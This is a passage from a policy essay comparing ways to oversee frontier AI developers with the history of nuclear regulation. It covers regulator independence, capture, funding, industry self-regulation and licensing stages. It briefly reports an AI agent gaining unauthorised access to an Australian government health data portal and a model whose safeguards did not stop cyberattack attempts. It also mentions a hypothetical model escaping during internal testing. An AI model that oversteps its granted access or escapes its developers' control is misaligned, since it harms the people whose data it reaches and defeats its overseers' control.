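- international cooperation, including a convention on AI safety

Targeted rules and a general duty on developers make up for each other's weaknesses. A general duty might catch dangers that nobody has thought of, which targeted rules miss, but it does nothing to deter a fraudster. The committee acknowledged that domestic law of any kind has limited reach, because firms in the United States and China build most of the advanced models.

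AISI is the obvious candidate to hold the missing powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants the government to turn it into an independent regulator that can enforce safety standards. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* recommends instead that AISI be an independent technical body that improves testing methods, promotes international standards and supports outside assessors, but does not regulate. One argument for this is that companies will probably show unfinished work more readily to scientists who cannot fine them. But a tester who depends on a company's goodwill has a reason to keep criticism mild. Parliament could avoid the choice by giving another body the legal right of access and letting it send in AISI's scientists. The NRC does something similar when it commissions technical analysis from the American national laboratories.

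The government had not settled the question by December 2026. According to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025), it had agreed with a different Commons committee in January 2025 that AI needed its own legislation, and had promised to consult shortly on binding rules for developers of the most powerful models. Nearly two years later, there were still no such rules. In September 2026, Narayan (2026) wrote to the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, that ministers were keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". A month later, in the speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026), Narayan promised to legislate "wherever necessary".

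Narayan also recalled in that speech that Britain's early child labour laws achieved little until 1833, when the government appointed four factory inspectors to cover thousands of mills. He concluded that laws need expert institutions to enforce them. Britain has the opposite problem with frontier AI, because it has built the expert institution but not yet passed the law.

On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for an international agreement: human control of AI, openness about its risks, independent checks on developers, and the use of AI for good. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) offered companies independent evaluation by AISI and announced a Cabinet committee on AI, but not a regulator. Burnham told MPs that independent experts might work inside the laboratories, according to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s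 AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026). Byrne asked whether the companies would accept this, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's evidence on its use of AI to keep AI safe. Burnham replied that his principles had come out of talks with the companies, and that some people at the companies thought intervention was needed. That is encouraging, but companies can still refuse evaluation.

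### A dedicated agency

The usual American response to a dangerous technology is to give an expert agency authority over it, as Congress did with aviation and nuclear power. *When code isn't law* (2025), by Brian Judge, Mark Nitzberg and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, examined whether this would work for AI. Their main worry was that a regulator cannot check a model the way it checks an engineered product. Programmers write the instructions in ordinary software, so an auditor can in principle compare them with a rule. But a model's behaviour emerges from training, and nobody can determine it by reading the weights.

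Judge and his co-authors concluded that governments should adapt the expert agency rather than abandon it. They favoured centralising authority, licensing developers, requiring them to disclose information about their training data and models, and giving the agency the capacity to intervene quickly. They also wanted formal verification (mathematical proof that a system will stay within stated limits) and public support for research into designs that allow it. Developers do not offer such proofs for today's general-purpose models, so an agency created now would depend mostly on tests, containment and its power to intervene.

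A single agency also makes better use of scarce specialists. Few people can test a frontier model well, and a government that divides them among ten sector regulators may leave each with one or two. In September 2026, Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights came to favour a new body with real powers over the whole AI supply chain, as Woollacott (2026) reported in *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*.

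Australia has gone further. On 10 November 2026 Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced a regulator for all frontier AI companies operating in the country, after an OpenAI agent had gained unauthorised access to a government health data portal in June. According to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026), companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, keep security controls in place throughout development and deployment, and report incidents to the government quickly. White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* adds that they would have to assess risks and keep the government informed about their safety frameworks. The regulator could impose significant penalties. The government also accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had commissioned after the incident, including one to consider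 criminal penalties for the worst breaches.

By December this was still a plan. Mills (2026), in *AI Safety Obligations Mandated for Frontier Developers*, expected a bill in early 2027 and noted that the government had not yet specified the civil penalties. EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026) reported that the government had set no date.

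An Australian regulator would have leverage mainly because companies want to do business in Australia. That may be enough to secure reports and outside evaluations, which cost a developer little compared with losing its Australian customers. The same leverage is less suited to supervising security "across all stages of development", since most of that work happens in American offices and data centres that an Australian inspector has no right to enter. If the duties became expensive, a developer could also delay releasing its best models in Australia or withhold them entirely.

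An agency in the United States, where most of the leading developers are based, would have far more reach. Amodei has proposed one modeled on the aviation authority, and a bill from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner includes an AI Safety Board. Both were still proposals in December 2026.

### A supranational office

Only the European Commission can enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, so a developer does not have to deal with 27 national regulators. The Commission supervises these models through its AI Office, which it created in 2024. National authorities supervise most of the high-risk systems that companies build with AI. Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through outside experts. The Commission can also fine a developer or require it to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.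 A panel of independent scientists can alert the AI Office to dangers it has missed.

Nuclear power has no close equivalent. The EU has binding directives on nuclear safety, but national regulators license and inspect the reactors, which makes sense because a reactor stays in one country. An AI developer usually offers the same model across Europe at once, so 27 national regulators would mostly repeat each other's examinations and compete for the same few experts. The size of the European market also makes the AI Office much harder for developers to ignore than a smaller country's regulator.

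The AI Office's weakness is its position inside the European Commission, which also funds European AI, promotes its use and negotiates trade with the United States, where many of the companies the Office supervises are based. The Office has both staff who encourage companies to adopt AI and staff who enforce the Act. A nuclear regulator organised this way would have trouble showing that it was separate from the bodies that promote nuclear power, as the Convention on Nuclear Safety calls for.

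### An industry body under public supervision

American stockbrokers pay for much of their own supervision. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, writes rules for brokers, inspects them, and can fine or suspend them. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a similar organisation for AI, an American-led Frontier AI Standards Body. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release, and the body would test them for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first, then required for deploying a model in the United States once the process had been shown to work.

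Three days later Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan, based on FINRA, that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The review was still under way on 23 July, when the Council on Foreign Relations published *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* by Vinh Nguyen, Elham Tabassi and Kat Duffy. Nguyen had been chief AI officer of the National Security Agency, and Tabassi had been chief AI adviser at NIST. They thought a body modelled on FINRA could work, but that its success would depend on the answers to five questions.

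The first question about an industry-funded regulator is how it can be independent of the companies that pay for it. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that issued complicated securities also paid the agencies that rated them, and the ratings turned out to be far too generous. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has a board on which public members outnumber industry members as a safeguard, though critics worry that the public members' interests can shift over time.

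National security was another difficulty. FINRA's inspections do not uncover state secrets, but a body with early access to every frontier model would quickly learn things that a hostile government would want to know, and spies would target it. The intelligence agencies could respond by taking the body over, which would remove much of its value as a public watchdog, or by keeping it away from sensitive matters, which might leave some of the most dangerous capabilities unexamined.

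The third problem was legitimacy. Governments in Brussels, London, Seoul and Tokyo would hesitate to let an American body with industry funding set international standards. Americans might also distrust it if it tested for the dangers that worry companies and security agencies but left out jobs, privacy and inequality. Nguyen and his co-authors also asked how the body would get access to models and hire people able to test them, since companies currently grant access one release at a time and employ most of the experts. Finally, they doubted that anyone could yet measure safety well enough to certify it, particularly in systems that change between tests.

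Their remedy first separates three jobs: defining what counts as safe, building the testing tools and carrying out the evaluations. AI companies should not fund the definitions, which would address the worst conflict of interest, in which a developer helps to pay for setting the standard it must meet. Companies could pay for shared tools through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons, which develops AI benchmarks.

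A body like FINRA also depends on the strength of its public supervisor. In 2024 a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling a broker, Alpine Securities, until the SEC could review the decision. A private AI body that wanted to keep a model off the market would probably need a similar public check. Nguyen and his co-authors suggest that it could report to the SEC, but the SEC's staff are experts in securities and would have trouble judging whether a test for biological weapons knowledge was strict enough.

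### Why peer pressure worked in nuclear power

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and by the end of the year the American nuclear industry had set up a body of its own, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every company that runs a commercial reactor in the United States belongs to INPO and helps pay for it. About every two years INPO sends a team to each plant, including experienced staff on loan from other companies. The team spends a week or two watching people work, compares what it sees with the best practice in the industry, and grades the plant, but INPO cannot fine anybody or shut a reactor.

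*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), by the political scientist Joseph Rees, examines how INPO influenced companies. INPO did not publish its grades for plants, but it showed them to the assembled chief executives once a year, so the head of a badly run plant sat among colleagues who knew it was badly run. Those colleagues had reason to care, because after Three Mile Island they knew the public would judge all of them by the worst, and American law makes every reactor owner help pay for a severe accident at anyone's plant. Insurance premiums also came to depend partly on the grades. Most power companies were regional monopolies, so they could share improvements with each other without losing customers.

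Peer pressure sometimes failed. INPO's evaluators criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but its owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little in response. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company's board a scathing assessment of its management, and the top executives left in 1988. Rees concluded that INPO was effective partly because companies knew the NRC could close a plant if persuasion failed. Nobody can say exactly how much INPO contributed to the industry's later improvement, because the NRC was tightening its supervision at the same time.

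In 2011 the presidential commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill recommended a safety institute like INPO for offshore drilling. It recognised that oil companies compete more directly than nuclear operators and have more technology to hide from one another. It also warned that the American Petroleum Institute, the industry's lobbying organisation, was too compromised to run such a body. The industry still founded its Center for Offshore Safety within the American Petroleum Institute.

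AI developers are more like oil companies in this respect. They compete for the same customers and researchers, and an outsider who examines a model's safeguards may learn something about how the company built it. They share the nuclear operators' fear that one firm's disaster would discredit the whole industry. But INPO began after a famous accident, in an industry whose regulator could already close plants. Hassabis's body would start as a voluntary scheme, and no American agency has power over AI developers comparable to the NRC's over nuclear operators.

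### Private certifiers and protection from lawsuits

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes replacing the single industry body with several competing ones. Dean Ball, then a researcher at several American think tanks, doubted that a central government regulator could adapt quickly enough. A government commission would license private organisations that are technically credible and independent of the industry. Each would write its own safety and security standards, certify the developers that choose to join, and audit them every year. The organisations would examine the whole company, including its internal models and working practices, because developers change their models so often that a certificate for one version would soon mean little.

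A certified developer would be protected from tort claims (civil lawsuits for harm) when somebody else misuses its model. If a criminal used the model to defraud a pensioner, the pensioner could sue the criminal but not the developer. The protection would not cover developers that had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Nor would it cover harm from a developer's own use of a model, such as an attack on people's computers by a model that escaped during internal testing.

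Ball compares AI developers with telephone companies, which fraud victims cannot sue just because the fraudster used a phone. He also worries that judges and juries without technical knowledge would otherwise write the first real safety standards for AI, case by case. Competing certifiers could try different methods, use AI to test models, and specialise, for example in models with public weights.

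Developers might flock to the most lenient certifier. To discourage this, Ball would make a certifier's customers share the risk. If a certifier negligently overlooks one company's failings, the commission can revoke its licence, and every company it certified then loses protection. Careful developers would therefore have a reason to avoid lax certifiers. Ball calls this a blunt instrument, and a commission might hesitate to use it if that meant stripping protection from three leading developers because of what a fourth had done. American prosecutors faced a similar difficulty with accounting firms. The collapse of Arthur Andersen in 2002 had left only four large ones, and when prosecutors settled a criminal case against KPMG in 2005, many thought they did so partly for fear of losing another.

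Exchanging certification for legal protection has more basic problems. It benefits the developer at the expense of people who are not party to the deal. The pensioner's claim against a criminal is worth little if the criminal can't be found or has no money. Ball notes that America's compensation scheme for vaccine injuries pays about 85 per cent of its money to victims, compared with roughly half in ordinary lawsuits, but his outline includes no such fund. He does suggest limiting full protection to harms below a threshold, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, courts might presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim could show otherwise, or the developer could lose the protection altogether.

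Immunity also weakens the incentive to do better than the certificate requires. A developer that might face a jury has some reason to fix a weakness its certifier missed, and a lawsuit can expose internal documents. Because the scheme is optional, it attracts only developers that fear being sued. If courts are reluctant to blame developers for their customers' crimes, immunity is worth little and the most careless companies can stay out. The scheme would work best in a country with strict liability for AI, which Ball wants to avoid.

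Ball concedes that at least some of the certifiers' experts would probably come from the AI industry and might have a financial interest in a developer. He suggests making them sell their shares, keeping recent industry employees off the certifiers' boards and capping the proportion of staff with industry experience. A California bill introduced in 2025, SB 813, would have had the state approve private certifiers on similar lines, but it stalled in the legislature that year.

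### Speed, expertise, accountability and capture

An industry can set up a regulatory body much faster than a legislature can. The power companies founded INPO about nine months after the Three Mile Island accident, whereas more than five years passed between the Commission's first draft of the AI Act in April 2021 and the enforcement of the Act's rules on models. Because AI changes so quickly, the body must also be able to adapt quickly once it exists. An agency that can revise its own requirements may keep up reasonably well, and competing certifiers might do better still, but sector regulators cannot adapt to risks outside their sectors.

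Private bodies have an advantage in expertise, since the companies employ most of the people who understand frontier models. AISI has weakened this argument by showing that a government can build a respected team. Competing certifiers might also make the shortage of experts worse. Five certifiers, for example, would need five teams able to test for biological and cyber risks, all hiring from the same small group of people as the developers.

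The public models are clearly better on accountability. The Commons committee argued that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government that answers to Parliament. A private certifier that decides how much help with a cyberattack is too much would be deciding for people who cannot vote it out. Secrecy would make it even less accountable. INPO could keep its grades confidential and still leave the public with some information, because the NRC publishes its own inspection reports.

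Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees or a political sponsor, threatens all five arrangements in different ways. A minister can pressure a public agency, whose staff may also hope for jobs in the industry. An industry body depends on the companies' money from the start. Certifiers are the most vulnerable, because a developer that dislikes one can switch to another. Legislators, courts and journalists can expose a captured public agency for departing from its purpose, whereas a certifier profits from keeping its customers happy.

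A government can also combine these approaches. In US nuclear power, the NRC issues licences and INPO pushes plants to do better than the licences require. This suggests that a public body should have the right to examine AI models and the power to stop them, even if companies pay for testing tools and private experts do much of the work. A voluntary industry body could still be useful while legislators write the law, because a later regulator could build on its tests. But legislators might treat it as a reason to put off the law. Hassabis's plan becomes compulsory only when the process has "proven itself", and a date in a statute would be harder to postpone.

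## Independence, money and expertise

A regulator with every power it needs can still be weak, because the people in charge may be unwilling to use those powers or may not know enough to use them well. Nuclear regulators have had both problems, and by 2026 both had appeared in AI oversight.

### How regulators lose their independence

An independent regulator can make a decision that the industry or the government dislikes without losing its leader, staff or budget. It still has to obey the law, and elected politicians decide its goals and powers. The economist George Stigler explained in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) why industries so often win regulators over, which they can do without bribes. A lenient rule may save a few companies a billion dollars, so each has a strong reason to lobby for it, while the cost is spread across millions of people who hardly notice.

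An agency is especially vulnerable if it must also promote the industry. Its managers then have to weigh each safety requirement against that goal, and they get more credit for a new plant than for preventing an accident. Political control is a separate danger, because a president or minister who can dismiss the regulator's head, cut its budget or hold back its findings can make it lenient towards a favoured company or harsh towards a disliked one.

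A regulator can also become lenient if industry funds it, as the securities industry funds FINRA, or if its officials hope for industry jobs. Reliance on the industry's knowledge is harder to spot, because everyone involved may be honest. If only the company can run a test or interpret the result, officials have to ask it what is feasible, and they may gradually come to see the problem as the company does.

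Capture is hard to prove because a lenient decision may also be the right one. The best evidence comes from official inquiries, where investigators can read internal documents and question witnesses. But governments usually order inquiries after something has gone wrong, so the findings reveal little about cases where leniency did no harm.

### The Atomic Energy Commission and the NRC

Congress created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1946, mainly to develop weapons. In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies and gave the AEC the job of both encouraging them and protecting the public. The conflict between these roles became obvious in 1972 and 1973, at hearings on the AEC's rule for emergency reactor cooling. Engineers from the AEC's laboratories testified that they doubted the cooling systems would work as the commission assumed, and some complained that officials had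 censored their reports.

The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the AEC and gave its development work to a new energy agency and its regulatory work to the NRC, whose first commissioners took office in January 1975. Four of the five had experience at the AEC, according to *The transformation of the NRC* (Geiger, 2026), a history of the commissioners in the American Nuclear Society's magazine. In 1979, the presidential commission on the Three Mile Island accident reported that some of the AEC's "old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC.

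A later case shows that a regulator with no duty to promote an industry can still be too lenient with it. In 2001 NRC staff wanted the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio to shut down by the end of the year so that engineers could check for cracks. The owner asked for more time, and the NRC let the plant run until February 2002. Workers then found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general, who investigates the agency from within, concluded that the NRC had allowed the delay largely to spare the owner the cost of an early shutdown.

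Presidents have always had some influence over the NRC, because they choose which commissioner is chairman. Jimmy Carter replaced Joseph Hendrie as chairman after Three Mile Island. Ronald Reagan made Hendrie chairman again in 1981, which, Geiger notes, observers saw as a reaction to slow licensing. But the chairmen whom Carter and Reagan demoted stayed on the commission and kept their votes.

### Japan before Fukushima

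From 2001, Japan's main nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry, which promoted nuclear power. In March 2011 a tsunami flooded the Fukushima Daiichi plant and knocked out its electricity supply. The cooling systems failed, and three reactor cores melted.

The Japanese parliament set up an independent commission, chaired by the physician Kiyoshi Kurokawa, which interviewed 1,167 people and reported in July 2012. It called the accident man-made and blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO", the company that ran the plant. NISA and TEPCO had both known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all power. NISA also knew that TEPCO had done nothing to reduce the risk, but gave it no specific instructions.

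The inquiry described how the regulators had deferred to the industry. A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, had told power companies years earlier that they need not plan for a long loss of all power, and then asked them to write the justification. NISA also failed to pass on precautions that the NRC had ordered after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The inquiry thought these precautions might have prevented the accident. It found that NISA lacked expertise as well as independence. NISA's officials moved between regulating nuclear power and working elsewhere in the ministry, so few became specialists and many could expect to work for the promoters of nuclear power again.

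In a preface to the English edition, Kurokawa blamed Japanese habits such as deference to authority. That explanation is too narrow, because the AEC had much the same conflict of interest in a very different culture. Parliament responded to the accident by creating a new Nuclear Regulation Authority outside the industry ministry, which took over in September 2012. The authority has five commissioners with fixed terms, and its staff generally may not return to ministries that promote nuclear power.

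### The 2025 orders and the case for speed

In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies, including the NRC, to submit important new rules to the White House budget office for review. In May he ordered the NRC to rewrite its regulations within 18 months and set deadlines for licensing decisions. In June he dismissed Christopher Hanson, the first sitting NRC commissioner any president had removed. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Supreme Court later affirmed the president's power to dismiss the heads of independent agencies. More than 500 of the NRC's roughly 2,800 employees left during 2025, including its general counsel and many of its most senior technical experts.

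Critics say these changes sacrifice safety to politics. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the May order made the NRC consult the Departments of Defense and Energy about radiation limits, although both have reasons to want AI adopted quickly. Its claim that they lack relevant experience goes too far, since the Energy Department has long set radiation limits for workers at its own sites. Guerra and Khlaaf argue more convincingly that if officials treat electricity for AI as a matter of national security, they will put a higher value on new reactors and accept more risk to the public in return.

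The reformers reply that delay also does harm. A country that does not build a reactor may burn coal or gas instead, and the people harmed by that pollution are not counted in nuclear accident reports. The economists Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi estimated in 2019 that higher electricity prices after Japan closed its reactors caused more deaths in cold weather than the accident had caused. One criticism in the May order was that only two of the reactors authorised since 1978 had entered commercial operation. High construction costs, cheap gas and weak demand for electricity also explain that record, but an agency that is blamed for accidents and not for unbuilt plants has a reason to approve reactors slowly.

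Congress had already accepted part of this argument. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 told the NRC to help bring nuclear technology into use while continuing to protect the public. Ho Nieh, whom Trump made chairman in January 2026, says the NRC now "enables the safe use of nuclear technologies" without compromising safety. In *Are pro-nuclear politics a threat to public safety?*, Fairley quotes another of Nieh's goals, "Shovels go in the ground", and questions whether a regulator should measure its success that way. In March 2026 the NRC completed a licensing rule for new kinds of reactor 21 months ahead of its legal deadline, though finishing early doesn't show whether the rule is good.

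The reformers' case for faster decisions is reasonable, but it does not justify dismissing a commissioner. A government that wants quicker reviews can hire more reviewers, set deadlines and drop requirements that do little for safety, while still leaving each licence to people who can refuse it without risking their jobs. Losing almost a fifth of the staff makes it harder to review applications both quickly and carefully.

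The NRC was also becoming more political before 2025. Geiger found that 14 of the 20 commissioners appointed since 1996 had worked in politics, compared with about one in five in the early decades. Three of the five commissioners in 2026 had worked in the nuclear industry, about three times the historical share. Their industry experience does not necessarily mean that the industry has captured the regulator. Nieh was an executive at a power company, but he had spent more than 20 years at the NRC and is the first chairman to have served as one of its resident inspectors, who work at the plants they oversee.

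### The American testing centre in 2026

CAISI, the US government centre that tests AI models, cannot license or punish anyone. But it is the government's main source of independent technical knowledge about frontier models outside the security agencies, so its independence matters to any regulator that might use its results.

Like the AEC, it is responsible for both testing and promotion. It evaluates American models for dangerous abilities, but its parent, the U.S. Department of Commerce, also wants it to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies" by foreign governments. An official who finds a serious flaw in an American model therefore works for an organisation that is supposed to persuade other countries not to restrict such models too much.

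CAISSI had three heads between April and July 2026. The first, Collin Burns, had been a researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI and lasted four days, according to a letter from Representative Ro Khanna to the Commerce Secretary (2026). MeriTalk, citing the Washington Post, reported that the White House had him removed when it realised he had worked for Anthropic. The Commerce Department said it had chosen someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. A Commerce official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a new director within weeks. In November the head of NIST, CAISSI's parent agency, was still filling in as director.

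In June the administration told CAISSI to pause its public reports on AI models while agencies carried out a new executive order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which drew on a Wall Street Journal report. The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, supported the order's security aims but asked the White House to let CAISSI publish where it could, because outside researchers and companies build on its work.

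Some secrecy makes sense, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into a network would help attackers. But that does not explain why CAISSI also stopped reporting on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, as Khanna complained. Despite the halt, CAISSI and its British counterpart, AISI, published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July. It found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks.

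The administration has also kept its testing rules secret. It completed a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. The nonprofit Protect Democracy Project sued under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government that month. Officials later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It also became harder to tell whether tests existed after the Commerce Department took down a web page about its agreements to test models from Microsoft, Google and xAI, as The Next Web reported in *The US Commerce Department deletes website details*.

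The White House then took a more direct role in running CAISSI. In October the administration planned to have three senior CAISSI officials report to the president's science adviser and the National Cyber Director, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked CAISSI officials to report to one of its offices informally. Critics fear that political staff could now soften findings that embarrass the industry.

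Others think that CAISSI will gain influence and perhaps money by working closely with the president. British experience partly supports them. AISI began in 2023 as a taskforce that reported to the prime minister, whose support helped it recruit well-known researchers and get access to models. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department would struggle to persuade anyone to delay a release, but advisers who see the president regularly might succeed.

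But influence of this kind lasts only as long as the president's interest, and it is least useful when the findings are unwelcome. CAISSI would be better placed if it could both advise the White House and publish its conclusions without permission. An informal arrangement makes this harder, because Congress cannot easily tell who gave an instruction.

### Money and staff

CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News. The NRC's budget for the 2025 financial year is more than ninety times as large, at about $944 million according to its fee rule. The NRC oversees more than 90 power reactors, along with nuclear waste and thousands of hospitals and firms that use radioactive material. If it spent its whole budget on reactors, it would have roughly $10 million for each one, which is what CAISSI has for the whole AI industry.

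This comparison exaggerates the shortfall in one way, because the NRC licenses and inspects while CAISSI mostly tests, and only a handful of companies make frontier models. AISI is a fairer comparison, since it does similar work in a country with a much smaller AI industry. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISSI more money and support, which is encouraging, although a company may also prefer a well-funded centre without legal powers to a regulator that has them.

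The EU has given its AI Office much stronger powers but few people to use them. When the powers took effect in August 2026, the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The Office can bring in outside experts, but its own staff have to choose them, understand their results and defend decisions against a company's lawyers. By comparison, the NRC normally stations at least two inspectors at every nuclear power station, which takes more than 100 people, not counting the staff who review applications.

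Small teams depend more on the companies they check. An evaluator with little computing power has to borrow the developer's, and one with a week to test a model will probably start from the developer's list of risks. More money would reduce this dependence, but some information exists only inside the companies, so a regulator also needs a legal right to it.

### Which safeguards work

Fixed terms traditionally protect the head of a regulator from dismissal. NRC commissioners serve for five years, and the law let a president remove them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Hanson's dismissal and the Supreme Court's ruling have greatly weakened that protection in the United States, so a new American AI regulator could not rely on it. Other countries can still use fixed terms, although these do not stop people from leaving early. Geiger counted seven resignations among the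 ten commissioners who left the NRC from 2010 onwards.

A board with several members is harder to control than a single director, because a president has to replace a majority to change its decisions, and a member who disagrees can say so in public. The law allows no more than three of the five NRC commissioners to belong to one party. But boards can be slow and may make it unclear who is responsible. For such reasons, the Three Mile Island inquiry recommended replacing the NRC's commission with a single administrator. President Carter kept the commission but gave its chairman more authority, especially in emergencies. An AI regulator could similarly have a board that sets standards and a chief executive who can act within hours when a model escapes its developer's control.

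Companies can pay for a public regulator without controlling it. The NRC must recover nearly all its budget, apart from some excluded activities, through fees on the industry. In 2025 it charged $318 per hour of staff time, plus an annual fee of around $5 million for each power reactor. The money goes to the Treasury, and Congress decides what the NRC may spend, so an unhappy company cannot withhold its share. Companies can still lobby Congress, which in 2019 capped the annual fees for reactors.

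The same method would suit frontier AI, where the companies can easily afford it. A levy of $100 million a year would give CAISSI ten times its present allocation, and would equal about 0.02% of the value of the computing agreements that Anthropic reportedly signed in eleven months. But because there are only a few large developers, one company might supply a quarter of the money, and the budget could fall short if that company left or went bankrupt. To cover that risk, Congress could guarantee the budget from general taxation and use the levy to repay the Treasury.

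Pay is a harder problem, because the best AI researchers can earn many times the salary of a senior official. Congress lets financial regulators such as the SEC pay more than the ordinary federal scale, and AISI has advertised technical posts at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the British civil service. Neither body can match a grant of shares in a successful AI company. An AI regulator can offer interesting work, early access to many companies' models and a chance to serve the public, but the first two depend on it having enough authority and computing power.

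Rules on conflicts of interest have to allow for the same shortage. A cooling-off period makes an official wait before taking a job in the industry, or keeps a new recruit from handling a former employer's affairs. A long wait protects the public better but deters researchers whose knowledge may be out of date within a year or two. A more practical approach is to make recruits sell their shares and bar them from decisions about a former employer for a year or two. With rules like these, a government could have appointed someone with Burns's background openly, and he would have known in advance what was expected of him. The NRC also limits how long a resident inspector may stay at one plant, usually to seven years, because familiarity can make people lenient even if they never intend to change jobs.

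A legal duty to publish findings costs little and does not depend on the director being incorruptible. Officials could silence CAISSI with an instruction because no law obliged it to report. Legislators could require a public summary of every completed evaluation by a fixed date, and let the regulator leave out details that would help an attacker if it gave the full version to a committee of the legislature. Companies would also benefit, since they can dispute a published finding more easily than a rumour. Publication cannot make a government act. A regulator that expects trouble might also avoid testing for awkward problems, so the law should specify which risks the regulator must examine.

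## Permission before training, use or release

In most countries, nobody may build or run a nuclear power station without a regulator's approval. In December 2026, frontier AI developers in the United States and Europe faced no rule this strict. The law required them to assess risks and disclose some of their findings, but they could start training a model or use one internally without asking permission. Several proposals would require permission, and they differ mainly in which developers must ask and how early.

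### How a reactor gets permission

An American power company needs the NRC's agreement at several points in the life of a plant.

| Stage | What the company submits | What the NRC decides |
|---|---|---|
| Site | Studies of earthquakes, floods and the nearby population, with an environmental report | Whether a reactor could safely stand there |
| Construction | A preliminary design and safety analysis, and evidence that the company is technically and financially fit | Whether building may begin |
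| Operation | The final design and safety analysis, operating limits, and plans for emergencies and security | Whether the company may load fuel and run the plant, at first for up to 40 years |
| Modification | An analysis of the proposed change | Whether to amend the licence |
| Decommissioning | A plan and cost estimate, and later a survey of the remaining contamination | Whether the site is clean enough to end the licence |

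A separate site permit is optional, and since 1989 a company has been able to apply for a single licence to build and operate a plant. Under the older two-step route, it could finish a plant and still fail to get an operating licence in time to use it. The owner of the Shoreham plant on Long Island, New York, spent about $6 billion on a reactor that never entered commercial service, largely because the county refused to take part in the evacuation planning that the NRC demanded after Three Mile Island. With a combined licence, the NRC settles most questions before construction and writes acceptance tests into the licence. The company may load fuel only after the finished plant has passed these tests.

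Operators also modify plants after they open, and the NRC could not review every change. An operator may therefore make a change without prior NRC approval if, among other conditions, it would cause no more than a minimal increase in the likelihood or consequences of an accident. Bigger changes, such as running the reactor at higher power, need a licence amendment.

The NRC completed the latest version of these rules, Part 53, in March 2026. The older rules were written for large water-cooled reactors and specify much of their equipment. Part 53 sets out what any design must achieve and leaves the designer of, say, a molten-salt reactor to show how it will do so. It covers siting, construction, operation and decommissioning in one set of rules, though a company may still choose the older routes. Part 53 changes much of what an applicant has to show, but the applicant still needs permission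 at largely the same stages.

### From registration to approval

Governments can ask for much less than a licence. For AI, the options run from weakest to strongest roughly as follows.

1. Registration. A developer tells the government who it is and which models it has. Officials learn whom to call in an emergency and not much else.
2. Advance notice. The EU's AI Act gives a company two weeks to notify the Commission once it knows that a model will cross the computing threshold. That can happen before training ends, because companies plan their computing power in advance. An order that President Biden signed in 2023 required similar reports in the United States until President Trump revoked it in January 2025.
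3. Testing before release. An outsider examines the finished model but cannot stop it. Britain's AISI works this way, with the developer's consent, and Hassabis's 30-day review would begin this way too.
4. Approval to release. China comes closest. A company whose chatbot could influence public opinion has to complete a security assessment and register with the internet regulator before launch, and in practice officials test the service and can turn it down.
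5. Approval to train. The developer may not begin a large training run until a regulator agrees. Neither the United States, China nor the EU requires this.

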